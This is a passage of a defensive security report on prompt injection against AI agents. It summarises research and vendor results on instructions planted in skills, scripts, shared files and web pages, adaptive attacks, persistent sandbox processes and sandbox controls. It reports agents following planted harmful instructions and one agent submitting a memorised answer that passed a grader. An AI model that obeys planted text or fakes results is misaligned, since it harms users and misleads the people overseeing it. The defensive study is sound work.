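An attempt to make an agent do something unauthorized counted as a success if it had any unauthorized effect, even one confined to a single answer. Wang and colleagues also graded how far each effect spread, on a scale they call the blast radius. The last column shows DB-GPT's results over 150 such attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Level | How far the effect reached | Share of attempts |
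|---|---|---|
| BR0 | No unauthorized effect | 59.3% |
| BR1 | One response | 10.7% |
| BR2 | Later turns of the same session | 18.7% |
| BR3 | The container or sandbox running the agent | 11.3% |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network or files outside the permitted workspace | 0% |

On the other three open-source systems, 2.7% to 9.3% of attempts reached the highest level. DataInterpreter had the largest share even though it usually failed to connect to the database, which stopped most attacks before they began. These figures don't isolate the effect of planted text, because three of the six techniques behind them put the attack in the user's own requests.

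The resource attacks are weaker evidence about planted text, because the attacker wrote the request. An attack counted as successful if it used more than five times the tokens or running time of a harmless task on the same database. In the worst case, requests designed to produce one expensive query made LAMBDA take 46.2 times as long on average. That average seems to cover only the nine attacks out of 25 that succeeded. Eight runs hit the researchers' 30-minute limit, so the average depends heavily on where they set that limit.

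Requests that set off sprawling or circular searches succeeded against Databricks at rates of 76% and 80%. But the definition of success relies on token counts and running times, which the commercial services didn't reveal, so it is unclear how the researchers judged those attacks.

### Instructions hidden in skills and scripts

Skills are reusable instructions that often include scripts and usually come from third parties. In the Cowork attack, a malicious Word file imitated one. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, giving 202 combinations. In 76 of these, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. The other 126 used instructions that could be legitimate in some organizations, such as one to back up every edited presentation to a "central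 server", which belonged to the attacker.

The researchers tested models from late 2025 in their makers' coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Without a policy on whether the ambiguous actions were allowed, agents carried them out 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. Not all of these were clearly failures, since a user who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it. The plainly harmful instructions are a better test. Haiku 4.5 followed 8.5% of them, Opus 4.5 15.9%, Sonnet 4.5 46.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. Haiku was the smallest Claude model tested, so resistance did not simply increase with size.

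Hiding the harmful part in a script made the attacks work more often. The ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script and 53.8% when it was in the skill's text. For the plainly harmful attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The paper's text gives an average increase of over 30 percentage points, but its figures show increases of 18 and 9 points. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it.

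Schmotz and colleagues also tried a warning that explicitly forbade the ambiguous action. Across three models, this lowered the attack's success rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker could also write a sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent loads before the user's task, the rate with the warning rose back to 43.7%. The warning was unusually specific because the researchers knew what the attack would be. An operator's general policy would probably help less.

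These rates don't apply directly to the price workbook, because an agent has good reason to follow a skill, whereas a supplier's note is supposed to be data. The attacks were also simple, and the researchers expect that text tailored to one task and one agent could succeed much more often.

### The newest models in a shared workspace

*APEX-HARM* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models on finance, law and consulting tasks. In each task, the agent had 115 to 328 files, email, chat, a calendar and the ability to run code. The attacker was a colleague or collaborator who could write to some of the shared folders. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specific harmful action, such as emailing confidential information or putting it in a folder the attacker could read.

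Each model completed 180 runs. In 120, the attacker planted text in files or messages, sometimes including instructions to run a script that the attacker had also planted. In the other 60, the user asked the agent to run a script without knowing that the attacker had written or replaced it. The table combines the paper's attack categories into these two groups.

| Model | Planted text (120 runs) | Script the user asked for (60 runs) |
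|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 88% |

Newer models were much better at ignoring planted text. The rate at which OpenAI's models followed it fell from 28% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra, and the rate for Google's models fell from 43% to 13% between two versions of Gemini Flash. Newer models improved far less on scripts, where only Opus 5 usually avoided the harm.

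GPT-6 Astra never followed the planted text in any of 120 runs, but it didn't always read it. In 60 runs, the attacker had planted the text beforehand, and Astra read it in 47 of them. In the other 60, a background program watched which files the agent opened and swapped in altered ones. Astra read the planted text in only about a fifth of those runs, so they are weaker evidence that it resists the attack.

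The script attacks are closer to malicious downloads than to prompt injection, because the agent was doing what its user had asked. Either way, the attacker's program runs with the agent's access, and the agent may have given it confidential figures. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary Python scripts succeeded least often, because agents could read them and refuse to run them. Compiled programs, which an agent can't read without extra work, succeeded more often on most models. Opus 5 responded to one unfamiliar compiled format by checking it more thoroughly.

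In a smaller test of 15 cases where the user hadn't asked for a script, GPT-5.6 Terra ran the attacker's script 60% of the time when a planted text file directed it to the script and 7% of the time without that file.

Success also depended on how the attacker delivered the text. A new file, named after the company and the analysis in the user's request, steered Terra in 10 of 20 cases. Adding text to a file the agent had opened on an earlier run never worked on Terra, which read the text in fewer than half of those cases. If a dishonest supplier can edit only one workbook, the agent is still almost certain to open it, because the analyst uploads that workbook and asks about it.

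Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model and attack only once, and the 180 runs came from 15 underlying tasks. The background program reacted to the agent's choice of files, but the researchers did not tune the attacks against a particular model. They leave adaptive attackers to future work, so a rate of zero means that a model resisted these attacks, but a determined attacker might still succeed.

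### What the companies report

AI companies publish their own test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards report how often prompt injections succeed in different settings and over different numbers of attempts. Some of the tests use adaptive attackers. The cards also include results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security firm.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July results for indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, so newer models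 are not always much more resistant. Anthropic published this comparison, so the figures for other companies' models come from a competitor, although an outside firm built the test.

Success rates vary widely with the task. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed without added safeguards. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result is more relevant to a model that writes a chart program, but many agents now do both kinds of work, so an instruction that fails in a source file might succeed on a web page that the same agent opens in a browser.

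Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the June system card, gives coding results against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker's success rate was 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had scored zero, so Anthropic had probably made the test harder. It is unclear from the summary how the percentages were calculated. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is very hard to steer. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed about 56% of the time.

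Browser tests raise the same problem. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an internal adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks encountered, 8.0% worked against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% worked with improved safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later system card, gives Opus 4.6 a browser rate of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The later figures probably count test environments in which at least one attack worked. It seems unlikely that the newer model was ten times worse, and the same table gives Claude Mythos Preview a rate of 0.68%, or 1 in 148.

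Part of the progress in both sets of browser figures comes from safeguards around the model, so an operator who builds a product without them may not get the same protection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but describes this as a result in Anthropic's own software.

The most recent results are more general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows that model doing at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so resistance to planted text and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together.

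Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which is designed for quick, repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than the larger models on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. Haiku's resistance matters because an operator who processes thousands of supplier files a day will often choose a cheaper model. None of these figures covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

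### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

However, the attempts are probably not independent. The next table compares the formula's results, calculated from the published single-attempt rates, with the test results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

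| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, although rounding could explain some of the gap for Opus 5. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and attacks always succeed in one of them and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, and after 100 attempts per scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of scenarios. If each attempt instead had a 1% chance of success in every scenario, the average rate would be the same, but the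 attacker would succeed in about 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each.

The formula can also give too low an answer, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from failures. A supplier can do much of this learning in private by opening an account with the same assistant, testing versions of the workbook until one works, and sending only that one, so the analyst's company would see a single attempt. The supplier's test environment may differ from the analyst's, which would make the successful version less reliable, but success rates after 100 or 200 attempts are still a better guide to this attacker than the rate after one.

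An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is doesn't need to keep targeting the same one. If a planted web page steers 0.2% of the agents that read it, and a million agents read it, it will steer 2,000 of them on average. Whether the attempts are independent affects only how much that total might vary.

### Whether training can make the problem rare

Developers train models to resist planted text by showing them examples and rewarding responses that ignore it. Meta SecAlign, one method that Schmotz and colleagues mention, trains a model not to follow any instruction in the part of its input marked as data.

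The reason for optimism is that results have improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra ignored every planted text it read in APEX-Harm, and Opus 5 more than halved its predecessor's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's newest models also withstood every attack in the outside evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. Haiku 5.5's results suggest that cheaper models can also become resistant quickly. If these trends continue, ordinary criminals may find it easier to steal passwords or publish malicious packages than to write text that steers a good model. Training can have that effect without being perfect, just as a spam filter is useful even though some spam gets through.

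Critics reply that a model can learn to resist the attacks in its training and tests without learning to resist new ones. Adaptive attacks support their view. Fu and colleagues used reworded requests and Choi and colleagues used false records, and both methods often worked where plain instructions had almost always failed. Even a change as crude as moving the instruction can help an attacker. When Schmotz and colleagues tried each harmful instruction at five positions in a skill file, at least one position worked for 66.7% of instructions on Sonnet 4.5, compared with 46.3% for single runs on a somewhat different set.

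These tests used older models. The adaptive results in Anthropic's cards suggest that the newest ones would do better against the same methods. But Anthropic both trained the models and built the attacker for its browser tests, so the attacker may miss the same weaknesses that the training missed. An independent attacker with plenty of time and computing power would be a better test. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5.

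A coding agent also can't ignore every instruction in the files it reads. Setup guides, error messages and skills are useful because they tell the agent what to do. Training can teach a model to reject an instruction to encrypt the user's files, but an instruction to back up a presentation might be company policy. To judge that, the agent must be told which servers the company approves, because training can't supply that information. Schmotz and colleagues therefore argue that larger models and filters won't solve the problem, and that agents need explicit rules about who may authorize an action. Automatic approval makes such rules more important because nobody is watching each step. The AI Now Institute drew attention to the risks of automatic approval in July 2026.

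Training can't protect against a run-time value that the model never reads, but it might help against attackers' scripts. Opus 5 avoided the harm in 88% of the runs where its user asked for an attacker's script. Its closer checks on unfamiliar programs suggest that a model can learn to inspect code before running it. Inspection protects the user only if the harmful code is there to inspect, which it wasn't in the Mozilla demonstration.

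## What a sandbox can and cannot restrict

A sandbox limits what a program can do even if no one has read the program or recognized it as harmful. How much it protects depends on its posture, which is the full set of permissions and limits in force while the code runs. In PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, the code never left its virtual machine, but it could send a loan estimate to a stranger because the posture allowed the upload.

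### The settings

| Setting | Harm it can stop | With the dishonest supplier's workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Files the code can read | Theft of files the task doesn't need | The program can't open the rival's quotation |
| Files it can write | Damage to other files, and code left where another program will run it | The program can save a chart but can't edit the analyst's startup files |
| Network destinations | Sending data out and fetching programs | The program can't contact the supplier's website |
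| User privileges | Changes to the operating system | The program can't turn off the firewall |
| Secrets present | Theft or misuse of passwords and keys | The program can't find a database password |
| Resource limits | Wasted time, memory and money | The oversized join stops at the memory limit |
| Lifetime | Leftovers from one task affecting the next | The next supplier's file opens in a clean environment |

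One loose setting can undo a strict one. A program with administrator rights may be able to switch off a firewall on the same machine. Permission to write a file can also let a program run code outside the sandbox. On many computers, for example, opening a terminal runs the commands in a file called .zshrc. If a sandboxed program can add a line to that file, the terminal will later run that line without the sandbox's restrictions.

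A program that draws a bar chart needs only one workbook to read, one place to save a picture and a short running time. A coding agent also has to install packages, run tests and sometimes contact outside services, so it is much harder to decide what its sandbox should allow.

### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* on 30 January 2026. The guidance makes three controls mandatory.

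The sandbox must block connections to arbitrary sites to prevent data theft and reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. NVIDIA also advises restricting domain name lookups, which Check Point Research used to leak data from ChatGPT.

The sandbox must also block writes outside the workspace, the folder where the agent works. This protects startup files, settings that control where other programs send data, and folders where an attacker could leave a doctored copy of Python.

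The agent must not be able to change its own configuration files, even those inside the workspace. These files include its standing instructions and its hooks, which are commands the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, often outside the sandbox. Under NVIDIA's rule, a user can't approve the agent's change and has to edit the file by hand. This control would have stopped the library in NVIDIA's test of Codex from writing the AGENTS.md file that delayed the finished program by five minutes.

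NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules. An agent's own software can check a command before running it, but it can't control the programs that the command starts. A rule in the operating system covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

The guidance adds six recommended controls:

- Block reads outside the workspace, apart from necessary exceptions.
- Put the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with the hooks, skills and MCP servers it starts.
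- Use a virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it could let code escape.
- Ask the user every time an action would break a rule, and never save the answer.
- Give the agent only the secrets its current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens.
- Destroy and rebuild the environment regularly.

NVIDIA based the division into mandatory and recommended controls on its team's experience and gives no success rates. Its later post *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* partly supports the division. Over six months of testing, strict egress limits forced the team to work through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly, which made attacks slower and less reliable. But the testers could often still get credentials by leading the agent, over several messages, to print them in the chat. A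 supplier can't read the analyst's chat, so this attack matters most where the attacker can talk to the agent. Even so, it suggests that keeping secrets out of the sandbox should be mandatory.

### Default network settings in three products

The vendors' documentation, in versions dating from April to November 2026, gives these defaults:

| Product | Network access while the agent works |
|---|---|
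| Codex on the user's computer | Off |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Off, after a setup phase with full internet access |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Package registries and other sites on an allowlist |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Package registries and other sites on an allowlist |

Codex has the strictest defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can normally write only in the workspace, where three folders that hold configuration or project history are read-only. AGENTS.md is not on the list of protected paths. Text from the web can still reach the model with the network off, because Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains.

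In the cloud version, Codex removes stored secrets when setup ends. This protects them if injected text steers the model later, but a malicious package that runs during setup would have access to both the secrets and the internet. A user who turns on internet access for the agent can restrict it to chosen sites, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also describes an option to allow only requests that retrieve information. That option would block a file upload like the one in the Claude attacks, but it wouldn't stop a program from putting data in the web address it requests, so the choice of allowed sites still matters.

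New Claude Code cloud environments start with "Limited" network access, with package managers allowed. A user can store an access key outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds it to requests for the sites the user has listed. A steered program then can't steal the key but can still use it on those sites. Storing a key for a site also generally opens that site to the agent, whatever the network setting. GitHub access is narrower because a proxy serves requests only for the projects attached to the session.

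Copilot cloud agent, which works on software projects hosted on GitHub, has a firewall that covers programs the agent starts from its command line, but not MCP servers or setup steps. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall. When it blocks a request, Copilot posts the address and the command responsible where the project's developers will read them, so the developers may learn of a failed attack.

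### What restrictions cost

Strict settings make agents less useful, which helps to explain why vendors leave package sites open. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running 12 models in coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

With no restrictions, the agent ran as root, the administrator account on Linux. The middle policy removed only its administrator rights. The strictest, based on controls from the US standards agency NIST, also made most folders read-only and sent all traffic through a proxy that allowed only 205 domains. Davidovich and colleagues adapted that list from Claude Code's cloud default. They deliberately left off 21 domains used by the tasks' standard solutions so that the list wouldn't be tailored to the test.

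Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost 21% more.

Seven tasks became impossible, six because they required the agent to write in a protected folder and one because it needed a file from a blocked site. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agent lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full policy. Most of that loss therefore came from removing administrator rights, which an agent often needs to install software in the usual way.

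Agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. They built missing tools from source code or looked for the same data elsewhere, and many ran out of time. On two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues repeated 100 times per policy with one model, the typical cost roughly tripled. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out through ordinary error messages. Telling them in advance might save some of this effort, but the researchers didn't test that.

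An operator can partly predict how much a new policy will lower agents' success rate by running known solutions under it. The success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%) on tasks where the standard solution still worked, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where it no longer worked and another solution existed.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the burden of the restrictions but not how well they protect. The 205 domains include GitHub, Anthropic's service and Amazon's file storage, where an attacker can open an account. The policy also left all files readable and the agent's configuration folder writable, so it doesn't meet NVIDIA's third mandatory control. Following all of NVIDIA's guidance could impose a greater burden.

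### Harm within the permitted limits

Code can do harm without exceeding its permissions. A program that calculates average prices has to read the workbook and return numbers, and a sandbox cannot check whether those numbers are correct. Even the strictest sandbox settings described in this section would not have stopped the false exchange rate in ShiftMag's workbook. NVIDIA's January guidance excludes manipulated output from its scope and treats it as the user's responsibility. To catch the error, the analyst would have to compare the result with another source or recalculate part of it.

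Restrictions may even increase the number of wrong answers. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the share that finished in time with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5% under the strictest policy. In one run on the task that needed a blocked file, the agent never obtained the data it was supposed to count, but it submitted the expected number and passed the automatic grader. The model may have memorized the answer. An agent that fills a gap in a supplier's price list this way could easily be wrong, and the chart would not reveal the error.

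The sandbox also cannot control what happens when people or programs outside it open or run files the code created inside it.

### A process that outlives its document

If a sandbox stays in use after a task ends, a program from that task can affect the next one. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, describes such an attack on ChatGPT's data-analysis sandbox, which the security company Trend Micro tested in 2024. A background program monitored uploads and replaced the links in Word and Excel documents with links to a phishing site. The user could then download an altered document and send it to colleagues.

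Park argues that one planted instruction could start a process that keeps running and affects every document in a session, which could last several hours. The attack needs no network access because the user takes the altered file out of the sandbox. Park's published example shows what such a process can do, but it starts the process with a direct request and he gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably planted text could start one. The product has also changed since 2024.

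Suppose the analyst opens the dishonest supplier's workbook and, an hour later in the same conversation, an honest competitor's. A leftover process could raise the competitor's prices before the second chart program reads them, even though neither the second workbook nor the second program contains anything suspicious. Stopping all background processes after each command would prevent this, but it wouldn't undo changes already made to files. Using a new environment for each supplier's workbook would prevent both problems. NVIDIA suggests either a new environment for each task or a regular rebuild, such as once a week, but a weekly rebuild would be far too infrequent here.

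The vendors' defaults provide only partial isolation. Anthropic starts each Claude Code cloud session in a fresh virtual machine, but restores the machine's files when the user returns after a pause. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex saves a prepared environment for up to 12 hours and, on business plans, shares it among everyone with access. A malicious package installed during setup could therefore reach several people's tasks before the saved copy expires. Codex discards the copy sooner if a user resets it or changes the setup script, environment variables or secrets.

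### Static checks and human approval

Operators often add checks on individual programs or commands. A static check, which examines code without running it, can reliably reject some dangerous patterns, such as a database query built by pasting in text from a workbook. Its main weakness is that a harmless-looking command can start a program that the check hasn't examined. Developers' agents constantly need to run tests and install packages, and NVIDIA's testers point out that if an attacker can influence the project's files, permission to do either amounts to permission to run anything. A list of approved commands gives little protection in that case.

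Human approval can stop an action that no rule anticipated. NVIDIA warns that people who receive many requests get used to approving them without reading, though it offers no figures. The wording of a request can also mislead an attentive user, as in the Excel attack, where the request said only "Add visualization". NVIDIA's advice never to save an approval helps, because permission for one legitimate edit to a startup file could later cover a malicious one, but it also increases the number of requests. The best remedy is probably to allow routine actions by rule and ask only about unusual ones. OpenAI does this for network access in its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

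Codex can also send approval requests to a second model instead of a person. This interrupts the user less, but the second model reviews only actions that would need approval anyway, so anything the sandbox allows goes ahead without review.

### Running a command in a staging copy

A static check has to predict what a command will do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, instead let the command run and decide afterwards whether to keep its effects:

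1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the real files, so any changes stay in the layer.
2. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy.
3. It translates this record into simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and compares them with a written policy.
4. It releases a network request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. It makes the file changes permanent only if the policy allows the whole command, and otherwise discards them.

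Tether also remembers earlier commands by labeling files. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and tries the same upload again, and this time Tether blocks it. When a program copies file *s* to file *d*, the new label is

σ(*d*) = σ(*s*) ⊔ loc(*d*)

Here σ is a file's label, loc(*d*) is the label of the destination folder, and ⊔ selects the stricter of the two. Copying the inventory through several temporary files doesn't remove its label. Tether also marks data as trusted or untrusted. A taint label is a mark that follows data from an untrusted source through every value and decision derived from it.

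Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two collections of software tasks, including runs in which the agent had been given a harmful side task, such as stealing a file. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). An open-source version of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, using Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the reviewer was given Tether's policy in writing, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer harmful ones (89.2%). The reviewer didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

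These figures are consistent with the outside evaluation of auto mode, in which no attack succeeded. In that evaluation, the attacker first had to steer a model that could refuse. Here, the agents were already carrying out the attack, and only the reviewer could stop it.

The policy may fall short of its perfect score on unfamiliar work, because Sistla and colleagues refined it by testing it on runs from the benchmarks used to score it. They also had a model try to get around Tether on ten tasks. The model succeeded in 40% of cases against an early version and in none after the team fixed the gaps it exposed. Other gaps may remain, but each has a specific cause that engineers can repair.

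Staging works only for effects the software can observe and hold back. Tether can't yet follow data through background processes or databases. It can block both entirely, but that would rule out many ordinary tasks. The prototype reads encrypted web traffic only for simulated sites, and its tracing is slow. It can also be too restrictive. If an agent searches every file on the machine for a word, Tether treats the agent as having read every secret in them and blocks later actions.

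Its main weakness is that it checks where data goes without checking what the data means. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other would need something to judge the content, although it isn't clear whether these are percentages of all runs. A chart program could read the workbook, use a false exchange rate and save a picture without breaking any rule about files or networks, so Tether would make the program's result permanent.

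## Matching the sandbox to the trust level of the input

An operator has to choose a sandbox's posture before the code runs, usually without knowing whether anyone has planted text in the material the model is reading. The operator can often find out who could have written that material, though, and there is an argument for basing the posture on the answer:

1. A model can't reliably tell planted instructions from data.
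2. Code that a model writes after reading a text may therefore serve the text's author instead of the user.
3. The sandbox limits what the code can do, whoever it serves.
4. The sandbox should therefore allow only what the operator would let the least trusted author in the context do.

The input is only as trustworthy as its least trusted author, because a single sentence from that author can steer the code. Including nine reliable files alongside a dishonest supplier's workbook doesn't make the workbook safer, and a program steered by the workbook could steal those files too.

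### Testing the argument

The claim that models can't tell instructions from data holds less well for recent models, but attackers still occasionally succeed against even very resistant ones such as Claude Opus 5. An operator who can't rule out a successful attack needs limits on the generated code that still work when the model fails.

A text can change what a program does even if the model never reads it, as the item code in row 350 of the workbook did, so the claim about code serving an author is too narrow. The sandbox's restrictions should therefore depend on every file the program can open, as well as on the model's context. For the same reason, code from a model that ignored every planted instruction would still need a sandbox.

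The sandbox limits theft, damage and waste, provided that the code can't escape from it, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers. A trust level can help with those by showing the analyst that a chart is based on figures only the supplier has checked.

The conclusion also needs something the premises leave out, which is how much there is to lose. Let *h* be the probability that an input's author is hostile, *p* the probability that hostile text steers the code, and *L* the largest loss the sandbox permits. The expected loss is then at most

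*h* × *p* × *L*

Suppose a hostile document has a 2% chance of causing the loss of everything valuable in the sandbox that reads it. If one public web page in 1,000 is hostile, and its sandbox holds only a dollar's worth of computing time, the expected loss per page is $0.00002. If one internal file in 100,000 is hostile, but its sandbox also holds records worth $10 million, the expected loss per file is $2. That is 100,000 times as much, even though the internal file deserves far more trust.

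These numbers are invented, and few operators could estimate real ones. Attackers also prefer valuable targets, so *h* tends to rise with *L*. Using a few grades of trust and sensitivity is more realistic than doing a calculation, but the example shows why operators can't choose a sandbox based on trust alone.

Sensitivity also depends on who would receive the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that record who could have written a piece of data and who may read it. When a program combines two pieces, anyone who could have written either may have influenced the result, but only people allowed to read both may see it. If the analyst's program reads the supplier's workbook and a rival's quotation, the labels combine like this:

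- Writers: {supplier} ∪ {rival} = {supplier, rival}
- Readers: {supplier, analyst} ∩ {rival, analyst} = {analyst}

Sending the workbook back to the supplier would reveal nothing new to him. Once the program has also read the quotation, its output should go only to the analyst.

### Settings for four kinds of input

The table applies both variables to four inputs. Where a task has several, the least trusted one decides the row.

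| Least trusted input | Nothing confidential within reach | Confidential files or working passwords within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Retrieval from public sites, with a limit on requests; no logins | No egress after the page has loaded; read-only copies of the files the task names; no passwords |
| Supplier's workbook | No egress; read the workbook and write to one output folder | No egress; read-only copies of the files the task names; database results only from queries the operator wrote |
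| Internal file by known staff | Packages from a company mirror; write in the workspace | Named internal services; read-only tokens that expire within an hour; approval before anything leaves the company |
| User's own text | Package and documentation sites on an allowlist; write in the workspace | Named services with short-lived tokens; approval for deletions, payments and messages |

Whatever the trust level of the input, the sandbox should limit time, memory and spending, protect configuration files, and be created anew for each task. Code generated from the user's own text shouldn't get unlimited access either, because models make mistakes and users paste in other people's words. When an Anthropic employee started Claude Code with an attacker's prompt, the prompt appeared to the software as something the employee had typed.

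The sandbox for the web page gets more network access than the one for the workbook, even though a stranger may have written the page. Nothing confidential is within its reach, and web research needs a network, while drawing a chart doesn't. Trust in the input and the sensitivity of the data within reach limit what a sandbox may allow, but the task may need less.

The row that applies can change during a conversation. The assistant starts in the bottom row when the analyst types a request, and moves up two rows when the analyst uploads the workbook. Permissions should then stay narrow for the rest of the session, because the supplier's text remains in the context and may have influenced the model's later messages. Any program already running needs the narrower limits too. To get the wider permissions back, the analyst should start a new conversation in a new sandbox.

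### Splitting a task into stages

The operator can sometimes avoid giving one program every permission the task needs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that gives each stage of a task its own permissions. To counter planted text, no stage can both read untrusted content and access the network.

Suppose the analyst wants the supplier's prices converted at today's exchange rate:

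1. A download program fetches the rate from a central bank. It has network access but can't open the workbook.
2. It sends the rate through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs.
3. A chart program receives the rate, opens the workbook and draws the chart. It has no network access.

If the supplier's data takes over the chart program, that program can't contact him. This protection depends on the direction of the pipe, because a chart program that sent its output to a program with network access could hide part of the rival's quotation in that output. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what a stage can do but not what it writes to the pipe. They also leave it to the developer to divide the task safely.

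The division has to extend to the model calls that write the programs, so the download program should come from a separate call that contains only the analyst's request. If a single call reads the workbook and the quotation and then writes both programs, the model can copy confidential figures into the text of the download program, which could then send them out without opening a file.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's starting time on the test machine, where the container system Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same short command. Sandlock is therefore fast enough to make a separate sandbox for each small step practical. It behaved as intended in all ten checks of its limits, such as an attempt to read a forbidden folder. Wang and Zheng didn't test it against planted instructions or measure whether agents completed fewer tasks when using it. They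 still recommend a virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

### Narrowing permissions as content arrives

Other designs attach taint labels to content and use them to decide what each action may do. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a layer of software between an agent and everything it can reach:

1. The software tags each incoming passage with a trust level based on its source, from the system's own instructions down to untrusted content.
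2. The tags follow the passage into the agent's memory.
3. Before each tool call, the software works out which files and network addresses that call may use.
4. The operating system applies this allowlist to the tool and to every program the tool starts.

When several people set permissions, AgentKernel allows only what all of them permit:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

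If the developer allows the workspace, package sites and a database, the operator allows the workspace and package sites, and the supplier's workbook limits the context to the workspace, the program gets only the workspace. It can access only what all three lists allow, so a careless entry in one can't override a restriction in another.

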